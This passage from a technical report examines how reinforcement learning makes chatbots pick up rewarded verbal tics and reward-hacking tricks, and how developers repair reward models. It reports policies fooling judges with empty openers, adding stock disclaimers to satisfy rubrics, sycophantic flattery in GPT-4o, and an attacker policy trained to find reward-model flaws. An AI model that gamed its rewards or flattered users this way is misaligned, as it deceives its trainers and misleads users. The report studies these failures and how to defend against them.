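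$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one of the eight responses, that response's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of those six gets about 0.5. If it accepts all eight, the rewards have no spread and every advantage is zero. An empty answer that fools the judge therefore gets the largest advantage when the policy's honest attempts fail.

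Early in training, the judges that were easiest to fool accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% to easy ones. An accepted trick received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

A trick can also fail, and a rejected response gets a negative advantage. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the other responses in the group:

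$$\text{average advantage} \;\propto\; \text{false-positive rate} - q$$

If the judge accepts a wording pattern 63% of the time, training strongly favors that pattern on hard problems, where the policy otherwise succeeds 20% of the time. On easy problems, the policy does about as well by solving them.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of difficulty, because the two sets of problems also differed in their mix of sources. But the gap in advantage remained among problems from a single source.

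### How far exposure applies to ordinary wording

The exposure study's main limitation is that the researchers planted most of the tricks themselves. In the main runs, the planted strings made up roughly a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 groups, which gives at most 0.03 rewards per step, about 70 times too few.

The researchers addressed part of this objection with six further runs, each containing only two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of the other two measures predicted different outcomes, and wrote down their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the outcome correctly in all six runs. This makes the basic mechanism convincing, at least for one small policy trained without a KL penalty on mathematics problems with whole-number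 answers.

It is unclear whether the same rule holds for lexical cues in real answers. A stock phrase changes the score only slightly, whereas an accepted "{" earns the full reward. But propensity is much less of an obstacle, because chatbots already produce compliments, hedges and friendly closings, while a capable policy has little reason to answer a question with "{". A policy that ended 2% of its answers with "Hope this helps!" would write the phrase about five times in every 256 responses without any seeding.

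The results with planted bonuses are consistent with this. The policy began exploiting the bonus for "feel free" phrases within 100 steps, but it never exploited the equally large bonus for blessings in the instruction-following tasks, where blessings are unusual. Developers could therefore predict which phrases a policy will pick up by multiplying how often it already uses each phrase by the phrase's effect on the score. None of these studies tested that version of the rule.

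### Stock disclaimers and rubrics

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward stock wording. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues examined almost 13,000 rubric criteria for medical questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). About 90% of the total weight went to criteria that check whether a response contains something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a warning, and only about 9% went to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content.

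Some criteria are easy to meet with a standard sentence. One is whether the response advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. A policy can meet this criterion by adding the same line to every answer.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B against these rubrics, using a judge that agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92% of criteria. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the policy met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any category. For criteria about stating specific facts, the share rose from 21.1% to 33.7%. For criteria that check for errors and unwanted content, the overall share fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

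The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but nearly three times as long, and the panel rated them lower for accuracy, relevance and overall quality.

The extra disclaimers didn't make the answers seem safer either. The panel's safety rating went from 5.76 to 5.61 on a scale from 1 to 7. The disclaimers may still have been useful, because the answers changed in many other ways and some of the new warnings may have been appropriate. The study also didn't separate stock warnings from ones that fitted the patient's situation.

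## Has this happened in widely used models?

At least two widely used chatbots seem to have picked up a word because a reward favoured it. ChatGPT began to mention goblins, and a version of Meta AI that Meta tested on its users said "bye" too often. The evidence is weaker for "delve", probably the best-known AI word. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, but the flattery seems to have had more to do with agreement than with particular words.

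### Goblins in ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The words appeared in metaphors, which an editor could usually remove without losing information.

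The numbers didn't seem alarming at the time. A bigger rise with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation, which found that the goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with the personality as without it:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

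The personality's instructions partly explain this. They told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language, though the published part doesn't mention creatures.

OpenAI then examined the rewards. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

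This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread to other responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. A fixed rise in the word's log-odds in every context would have this effect. The absolute increases could still differ greatly. If goblins appeared in 2% of Nerdy responses and 0.03% of the others, doubling both rates would add 2 percentage points to the first and 0.03 to the second.

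The habit probably spread to the next model through fine-tuning data. Developers often reuse a model's responses as fine-tuning examples, so a tic that reinforcement learning has made common can enter those examples and become more common. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had.

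OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which is never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

### Gaps in the goblin evidence

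All of OpenAI's figures are shares or relative changes. A 175% rise could take "goblin" from 4 responses in a million to 11 in a million, or from 4 in a thousand to 11 in a thousand, and few users would notice the smaller increase. OpenAI also doesn't report the number of datasets in its audit, the size of the difference in reward, or the kind of scorer that produced it.

The audit also didn't use counterfactual pairs. A response that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI reports no training run without the Nerdy reward, so the evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training is that the two rates rose together.

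Outsiders had trouble finding the goblins. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post published shortly before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena as confirming the trend from its own traffic. But the blogger tried short prompts on five GPT models and got few goblins. When asked for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. The post concluded that the evidence pointed away from human feedback training as the cause, but OpenAI's explanation soon contradicted this.

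One-word answers leave no room for metaphors, so they were a poor test of this habit. The post also included an open question about fantasy and adventure, again with ten answers per model. A model that mentioned goblins in one answer out of five would still produce ten answers with no goblins about 11% of the time.

### "Bye" and the love reaction

Meta's study has a control that OpenAI's account lacks. Users of Meta AI, the company's chatbot, can respond to a message with a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these "love" reactions. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on love, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in each. In a live test, each version answered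 at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on love | Responses with "bye" | Change in love reactions | Average helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | – | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | +9.7% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | +28% | 1.28 |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, for example when a user typed gibberish. In another sample conversation, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without those reactions. Average response length changed by no more than 2%, so longer answers can't explain the extra goodbyes.

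Han and colleagues traced the habit to the training data, where messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so "bye" probably marked the end of a pleasant conversation rather than causing the heart.

The format of the data made this mistake easier to make. Each love label comes from a separate conversation, so a reward model trained on these labels can attribute to the response a label that a user in a good mood would have left anyway. Most reward models instead learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, where the user's mood can't explain why one answer won.

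The reward model was nevertheless good at predicting love reactions overall. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions among real users. As in the exposure experiments, the reward model was exploited even though it was accurate overall.

The extra goodbyes contributed little to the rise in hearts. Even if the additional 2.1% of responses with "bye" earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would raise the total by about 2%, far less than the 28% in the table. Most of the gain probably came from a warmer tone, since the responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

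The love reward lowered helpfulness by 0.25 points between the first and last rows. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 56% preference for the version trained without it. The estimate comes from another reward model, not from human judges.

### Where "delve" came from

In abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had spread like this without an obvious reason and that GPT-3.5 also overused. The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and other likely training material, so ordinary training data didn't seem to explain the overuse. Juzek and Ward also checked a collection of English from around the world and found no support for the popular theory that the overuse of "delve" comes from annotators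 in countries such as Nigeria, where the word is supposedly more common.

The researchers suspected human feedback, but OpenAI hasn't released the labels or reward models behind ChatGPT. They used Meta's Llama models instead, because Meta publishes both a base version and a chat version that has gone through fine-tuning and preference training.

The 2024 study measured how well the base and chat versions of Llama 2 predicted 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them. The base version scored 1.62 on the human text and 1.63 on ChatGPT's (lower means easier to predict), while the chat version scored 1.05 and 0.89. The chat version had therefore moved towards ChatGPT's style, but that style involves much more than 21 words. With Llama 3, the chat version's two scores were almost equal, at about 1.17 each.

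Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared word frequencies in text from the base and chat versions of a small Llama 3.2 model. Each version received the first half of each of 9,853 abstracts and wrote a continuation. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the chat model's. "Nuanced" had the largest relative increase, from 0.6 to 51.4, but the size of that increase is imprecise because 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in the base model's 2.3 million words. "Radar" also made the top 20 because a few of the abstracts were about radar. Still, 28 of 32 words that earlier studies had listed as typical of AI were more common in the chat model's text.

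Preference training is only one of the differences between the two versions. Juzek and Ward consider supervised fine-tuning an unlikely cause, but *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It compared two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning introduced distinctive response patterns. Later stages widened some differences between models, such as those in stock openings and closings, and narrowed others. Supervised fine-tuning could therefore have introduced some of the words Llama uses unusually often.

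### Do people prefer the words?

If models learned these words from human feedback, people should prefer texts that contain them. Juzek and Ward tested this twice by asking people to choose between two abstracts.

| | 2024 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 201, from India | 400, 90% of them from Africa |
| Ratings analysed | 607 | 4,039 |
| Source of the words | The prompt required them | They varied naturally between drafts |
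| Result | Slight preference for abstracts without the words (p = 0.174) | 52.4% chose the abstract with more of the words (p < 0.01) |

The 2024 experiment's materials were flawed because ChatGPT had to use at least three of the words in each abstract, even if they didn't suit it. One sample abstract, on spinal injuries, refers to "the advancements in comprehending the relationship" between blood pressure and recovery. Participants could have rejected such an abstract because it was clumsy.

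Half of the pairs had a form of "delve" in the first sentence. For these, the regression implies that people chose the abstract without the words about 58% of the time, perhaps because many already associated "delve" with AI. For the other pairs, they chose the abstract with the words about 52% of the time, which is close to the 2025 result but based on only about 300 ratings. Even in ideal conditions, distinguishing a preference of 52.4% from chance would take about 1,700 ratings.

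In 2025 Juzek and Ward had Llama write 500 abstracts from each of 50 keyword lists, without forcing particular words into the text. For each list, they paired the abstract containing the most words typical of the chat model with the one containing the fewest, then kept 30 pairs with large differences and similar lengths. They also discarded every abstract containing any of the original 21 words, so this experiment provides no evidence about "delve".

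The result is less secure than its p-value suggests. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 of the pairs. A second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, also puts the preference at 52.4%, and its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The paper tests whether this estimate differs from zero, but it should be compared with 50%. The gap from 50% is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time.

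The word with the largest increase in Llama's output, "nuanced", is a further problem for the theory because participants seemed to dislike it. They chose the abstract with more of the typical words only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, as "delve" had. If so, annotators could have liked it before it became a familiar sign of AI, but an experiment run afterwards can't confirm that.

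The preference is also small. The formula for turning an imbalance into a score converts 52.4% to a bonus of about 0.10 points for a whole abstract's worth of such words. With $\beta = 0.1$, a phrase with that bonus would become about 2.6 times as common at the optimum. This could explain a modest increase, but "underscore" became 29 times as common.

Human feedback remains a plausible cause, but neither study tested a reward model. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) also uses human feedback to explain chatbots' habit of correcting themselves for emphasis, but acknowledges that this extrapolates from a study of single words and that its own measurements can't determine the cause.

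### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the model as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributed this to its own excessive focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and that the model's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report testing the new reward separately from the other changes.

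Wording doesn't seem to have been the main problem. OpenAI describes a model that flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Removing the compliments would not have stopped most of this, because praise and agreement are separate behaviours. Neither explanation mentions a particular phrase.

Before launch, the offline tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. User ratings were unlikely to reveal the sycophancy, because the new reward trained the model to earn those ratings.

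Developers have since begun to publish measurements of sycophancy, but these don't isolate wording. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic audit that rates models from 1 to 10, where lower means less sycophantic. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. The audit defines sycophancy to include excessive praise, agreement and contrition, so a model could improve its score without giving fewer compliments.

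### How directly each case ties a word to a reward

The table ranks the cases from the strongest link to the weakest.

| Case | Evidence that the reward favoured the word | Evidence that the reward made the word more common |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI and "bye" | Messages with the word received twice as many hearts in the training data | Three training runs that differed only in the weight on the reward |
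| ChatGPT and "goblin" | The reward was usually higher for responses with the word | Mentions rose during training, with no control run |
| Llama and "nuanced" or "underscore" | A slight human preference for abstracts with such words, but not for those with "nuanced" | A comparison of models before and after several kinds of training |
| GPT-4o | None for any particular word | None for any particular word |

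Meta's evidence is the strongest because the researchers changed the reward and then counted how often the word appeared. OpenAI's evidence is nearly as strong. Its case is the only one where anyone reported how the reward scored text containing the word, but there was no control run, so other causes may also have contributed to the increase in mentions of goblins.

It is hard to know how many similar tics the newest models have. Wu and colleagues reviewed evidence on models from eight developers up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the latest releases. Users reported both familiar problems and clearer prose, but often without the prompts or full outputs needed to check their accounts.

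## How can the reliance be reduced, and at what cost?

Some wording biases are easy to reduce. Removing one direction from a trained reward model's internal state eliminates most of its penalty for hedges, and adding a modest number of training pairs reduces errors involving jargon and vague claims. No repair tested so far works well on the bias towards agreeing with the user. The most common side effect is overcorrection, in which a reward model that favoured a cue ends up penalising it.

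### Adding pairs in which the cue loses

If a reward model favours jargon because technical answers were preferred too often in its training data, an obvious remedy is to add pairs in which they are rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for each of their five features. They took Skywork training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to include it, and kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and some ordinary Arena pairs, which kept the data from becoming too unusual.

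On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), and by 3.4 points for length. It rose for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two rises to overcorrection. Before the repair, the reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, and the list about as often. The added pairs lowered both rates, moving them away from the human rates.

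The method has no natural stopping point. Suppose 1,000 training pairs differ in jargon and the technical response wins 544 of them. If the pairs are otherwise even, 88 added losses bring its win rate to 50% and its weight to zero. With 1,000 added losses the win rate is 27%, and the weight becomes

$$\ln\frac{0.272}{0.728} \approx -0.98$$

That is a much stronger preference against jargon than the original 0.18-point preference for it. Real pairs change the preference less, because the losing response was already worse and a capable reward model can predict the result without changing how it scores jargon. Going below 50% was also right for jargon, since human raters chose the technical version only about a fifth of the time. They chose the agreeable version about half the time, so the same push went too far for sycophancy.

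The rise for sycophancy is weak evidence of harm, though, because it amounts to about four pairs in a hundred, and the raters' votes on those pairs were close to random. A developer who considers flattery a fault, whatever raters think of it, might count the change as progress.

### Swapping answers between prompts

Before adding training pairs to counter a cue, someone has to identify the cue. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoids this step for cues that don't depend on the prompt. An opener such as "Sure, here is the response:" fits any prompt, so answers to other prompts can reveal whether the reward model relies on it.

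For each prompt, the method takes the prompt's own two responses and four more from two other prompts, which gives 14 new pairs. In eight of them, only one response is on topic, and it is labeled the winner even if it was originally the rejected one. In the other six, both responses are off topic, and the pair is labeled a tie.

They tested the method by planting that opener in 10% of the chosen responses. Assume that no other response contains it. In the original data, a response with the opener then always beats one without it, so the formula for the weight has no finite answer. Among the new pairs, however, the opener often appears in an off-topic response that loses or ties. Each prompt contributes on average 0.10 original pairs that differ in the opener, 0.76 pairs of on-topic against off-topic responses, and 0.58 ties. Counting a tie as half a win, the response with the opener wins

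$$\frac{0.10 + 0.38 + 0.29}{0.10 + 0.76 + 0.58} \approx 53\%$$

of these comparisons, which corresponds to a weight of only 0.14. The actual balance was different, because the researchers kept only new pairs that an ordinary reward model had predicted badly. In best-of-8 and best-of-64 selection, the retrained model picked responses with the planted opener less often than the ordinary one did.

The repair more than tripled the training set, from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, mostly because of a 14-point gain on difficult chat questions, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers suspect that such artifacts are less of a problem in mathematics and code, which would leave less room for improvement there.

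The method treats stock phrases the same way as qualities that are good in any answer. Clear writing, for example, doesn't depend on the question, yet the method counts a clear off-topic answer and a muddled off-topic answer as a tie. Off-topic answers also do little to balance agreement with the user, because agreement exists only in relation to the user's message.

Other methods train the reward model to rely more on relevant features, rather than less on irrelevant ones. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) gives the example of CROME, which creates training pairs by changing relevant attributes of a response, so that these attributes have more influence on the score.

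### Retraining a judge to reject empty openers

Zhao and colleagues' training run had collapsed because the judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer. They fixed this flaw by adding 20,000 examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. To make each example, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to a question from the set, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it incorrect. These sentences typically only announce what the solution will do. None of the ten worthless responses used in testing was in the added data.

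The table compares three judges built on the same model. It gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned on the 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned on those and the 20,000 openers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

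Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in the average. The extra openers mattered more for the worst case, which a policy is more likely to exploit, and they barely reduced agreement with people.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce false positives. The average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

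The retraining works because an opener on its own is never a correct answer, so its label is obvious, but a compliment at the start of a good answer has no obvious label.

### Deleting a direction from a finished model

Fein and colleagues leave the training data alone and edit the reward model's internal state, a method called null-space projection. For hedges it works as follows:

1. Give the reward model the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Record the list of numbers, $h$, that it passes to its output layer for each.
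2. Average the lists for the hedged answers and for the plain ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Scale the difference to length 1. The result, $p$, is the direction that stands for hedging.
3. For every new response, measure how far $h$ extends along $p$ and subtract that part:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

4. Pass the result to the unchanged output layer. With $\alpha = 1$, the whole component disappears, and with $\alpha = 0.5$, half of it does.

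A real $h$ contains thousands of numbers, but suppose it has only two, the first for correctness and the second for hedging. Suppose also that the output layer computes $2 \times \text{correctness} - 3 \times \text{hedging}$. The hedging direction is then $p = (0, 1)$, and deleting it sets the second number to zero.

| Answer | $h$ | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
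| Hedged, correct | (1, 1) | −1 | 2 |
| Plain, wrong | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged, wrong | (0, 1) | −3 | 0 |

Before the repair, the hedged correct answer loses to the plain wrong one. Afterwards only correctness counts.

The results for real reward models come fairly close to this. In the next table, the first column shows how many percentage points accuracy drops when the correct answer contains a hedge. A negative figure means the hedge now helps slightly. The second column is a simple average over the four question sets.

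| Reward model | Accuracy lost | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 5% → 60% | 69.8% → 69.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 5% → 60% | 89.4% → 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 13% → 64% | 85.4% → 86.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 26% → 70% | 79.8% → 79.6% |
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 → −3.6 | 34% → 46% | 26.4% → 24.2% |

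For the four newer models, the repair had almost no effect on general accuracy. It also made the scores more sensitive to whether doubt was warranted. Before the repair, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the plain version of a correct answer 98% of the time on questions it had ranked correctly and 94% on the others. Afterwards the figures were 65% and 39%.

The effect carried over to ordinary chat responses, though weakly. On RewardBench 2, the repair changed the preferred response in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses 3.3 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.4 for the ones they replaced.

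A less obvious drawback is the change in the scale of the scores. In one Skywork model, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2. The rankings can stay the same, but reinforcement learning weighs the score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With gaps about a quarter as large, the same penalty is in effect about four times as strong, so a developer would have to tune it again.

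Correcting for stated confidence requires more caution. Fein and colleagues deleted the directions for "low", "medium" and "high" confidence and measured how well the confidence label the reward model preferred matched its correctness. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full deletion raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which was already the best calibrated, full deletion cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength deletion left it unchanged. In that model, the directions evidently carried useful information as well as bias. Finding the right deletion strength requires a set of questions with known answers.

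### Why deletion fails for agreement

In the two-number example, hedging and correctness are at right angles, so deleting one leaves the other intact. Agreement is harder to delete without losing accuracy because users are often right, and a reward model may represent "agrees with the user" partly as "is correct". Deleting agreement would then also delete some of what the model uses to judge correctness.

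Suppose the output layer gives 2 points for correctness and 1 point for a second feature found only in agreeable answers. If the measured agreement direction is $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, it points partly towards correctness. Deleting it has the same effect as changing the output layer's weights $v$ to

$$v - (v \cdot p)\,p = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

A correct answer's lead over a wrong one falls from 2 points to 0.8, and the second feature now lowers the score. In general, deletion changes the value of a one-unit improvement in quality by $-(v \cdot p)(p \cdot q)$, where $q$ is the direction for quality. The change is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are orthogonal or the score already does not depend on the cue.

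Fein and colleagues found this kind of damage. On mixed reasoning tasks, deletion cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B adopted a user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model got wrong by itself, the rate at which it accepted the user's correct answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On school mathematics, deletion made AllenAI-Llama-8B adopt wrong suggestions more often (from 75.6% to 88.7%) and accept correct ones far less often (from 96.3% to 27.6%).

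A further test supports the explanation. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the reward models' internal states and measured how well it separated two classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For hedged and plain answers in Skywork-Qwen-8B, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.56 after they deleted one direction. For agreement with wrong and with correct suggestions, the score was between 0.49 and 0.77 before any deletion, depending on the model. No single direction cleanly marks agreement with wrong suggestions, so deleting one can't cleanly remove it.

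### Separating the cue during training

A developer who is training a new reward model can try to keep the cue out of the score from the beginning. *ODIN* (2024) does this for length by giving the reward model two output layers, one for quality and one for length. Leaving out constants, the training loss is

$$\text{ranking loss}(r_Q + r_L) + |\rho(r_Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r_L, \text{length}) + |W_Q \cdot W_L|$$

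The sum of the two scores has to predict the human choice. The two correlations $\rho$ push the length score $r_L$ to follow length and the quality score $r_Q$ to be uncorrelated with it, and the last term keeps the layers' weights orthogonal. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score.

The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. The preferred response was longer in 66% of the test pairs, so losing less than one percentage point of accuracy seems a good trade.

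A reward model can still favor longer responses when its scores have almost no correlation with length. *ODIN* reports accuracy separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer response and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. These figures imply that the ordinary reward model picked the longer response about 78% of the time and the repaired one about 73%, still more often than people did. The correlation is calculated across responses to all prompts, whereas the policy learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues found that a different length correction also worked well across prompts but much less well among responses to the same prompt.

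The same design could work for hedges or exclamation marks, which a program can count. Applying it to undeserved praise would be harder, because the second output layer needs a measurement to track and undeserved praise is difficult to count.

### Training a policy to find the flaws

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automate the search for flaws. They train an attacking policy against two reward models at once. It earns

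$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

as long as the target model's score $R_1$ is above average for the prompt, so it learns to write text that the target scores highly and the second model scores low. Against three leading reward models, more than 80% of its attacks succeeded. The flaws it found included high scores for answers with no punctuation and for answers with random text in the middle.

The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs that rank an ordinary response above an attack, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies could train against the repaired models for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. Each round requires an extra reinforcement learning run and a new reward model.

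This method is poorly suited to most lexical cues. The attack searches for disagreement between two reward models, so it will miss any preference they share. All five models in the hedging study, for example, penalised hedges. The attack also searches for bad text, so it would miss an otherwise good answer that ends with "Hope this helps!", even if that ending raises its score by nearly a point.

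Disagreement between two reward models can help to identify strange text, but penalising it throughout training would mostly add noise. Its correlation with quality was −0.70 for the attacks but almost zero (−0.05) for ordinary responses.

### Making rubrics harder to satisfy with stock text

When an AI judge scores answers against a rubric, a sentence that satisfies one criterion can earn reward at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) makes that reward less reliable by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. The remaining criteria are the same for all responses to a prompt, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

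Dropout makes the reward for a stock sentence noisier but doesn't lower its average. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria and dropout removes five at random. A disclaimer that satisfies one criterion earns a tenth of the total without dropout. With dropout, it earns a fifth of the total half the time and nothing otherwise, which still averages a tenth. The reward is therefore more erratic for an answer that stands out on only one criterion than for one that is better on many. The researchers offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

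They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regrade answers to unfamiliar questions. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Questions | Dropout | Best score during training | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
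| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline without preventing it. On the science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The two peaks are similar, so a developer who can regularly check the model with a stronger judge could get much of the same benefit by stopping training early. Dropout requires no extra judge calls and barely changes the reward on the training rubrics. But when 60% of the criteria were dropped, the medical score late in training was slightly worse than without dropout. Each setting was also run only once, and the best dropout rate varied between the smaller models.

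Dropout does seem to affect wording. Late in training, answers from the run without dropout were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, while answers from the dropout runs stayed more varied.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward a disclaimer and each is dropped with 50% probability, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping them as a group raises this to 50%, and it improved the stronger judge's scores further at every model size.

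Criteria can also be improved before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a bad response that still meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France and then places it in Asia. Another model rewrites the rubric to catch the error, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. Scoring with the final rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. A stock sentence can still earn credit for the criterion it targets, but fewer bad responses can get full marks.

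### Banning words

Companies also use blunter methods. To reduce ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, OpenAI both removed a reward and filtered the training data by word, so it is hard to tell how much the filter contributed.

A word filter ignores context, so it deletes good answers about fantasy games along with irrelevant metaphors. It also doesn't change any preference in the scorer. If a reward favours whimsical metaphors, a policy that stops mentioning goblins can switch to another creature, much as Lyu and colleagues' policy learned a new exploit after they blocked the first. Removing the reward addresses the cause, but filtering is still useful because it stops old examples from teaching the habit to the next model.

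Filtering out words of praise would be even cruder, because honest feedback uses them too. An AI judge is more flexible because it can apply a rule based on meaning. Moonshot AI's rubrics for Kimi K2, an open-weight model, reportedly prohibit opening praise and self-justification, in which an answer explains why it is good. Because the praise rule covers only openings, it allows praise that is part of the feedback a user asked for, but it also allows excessive praise later in the answer.

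### When a repair overshoots

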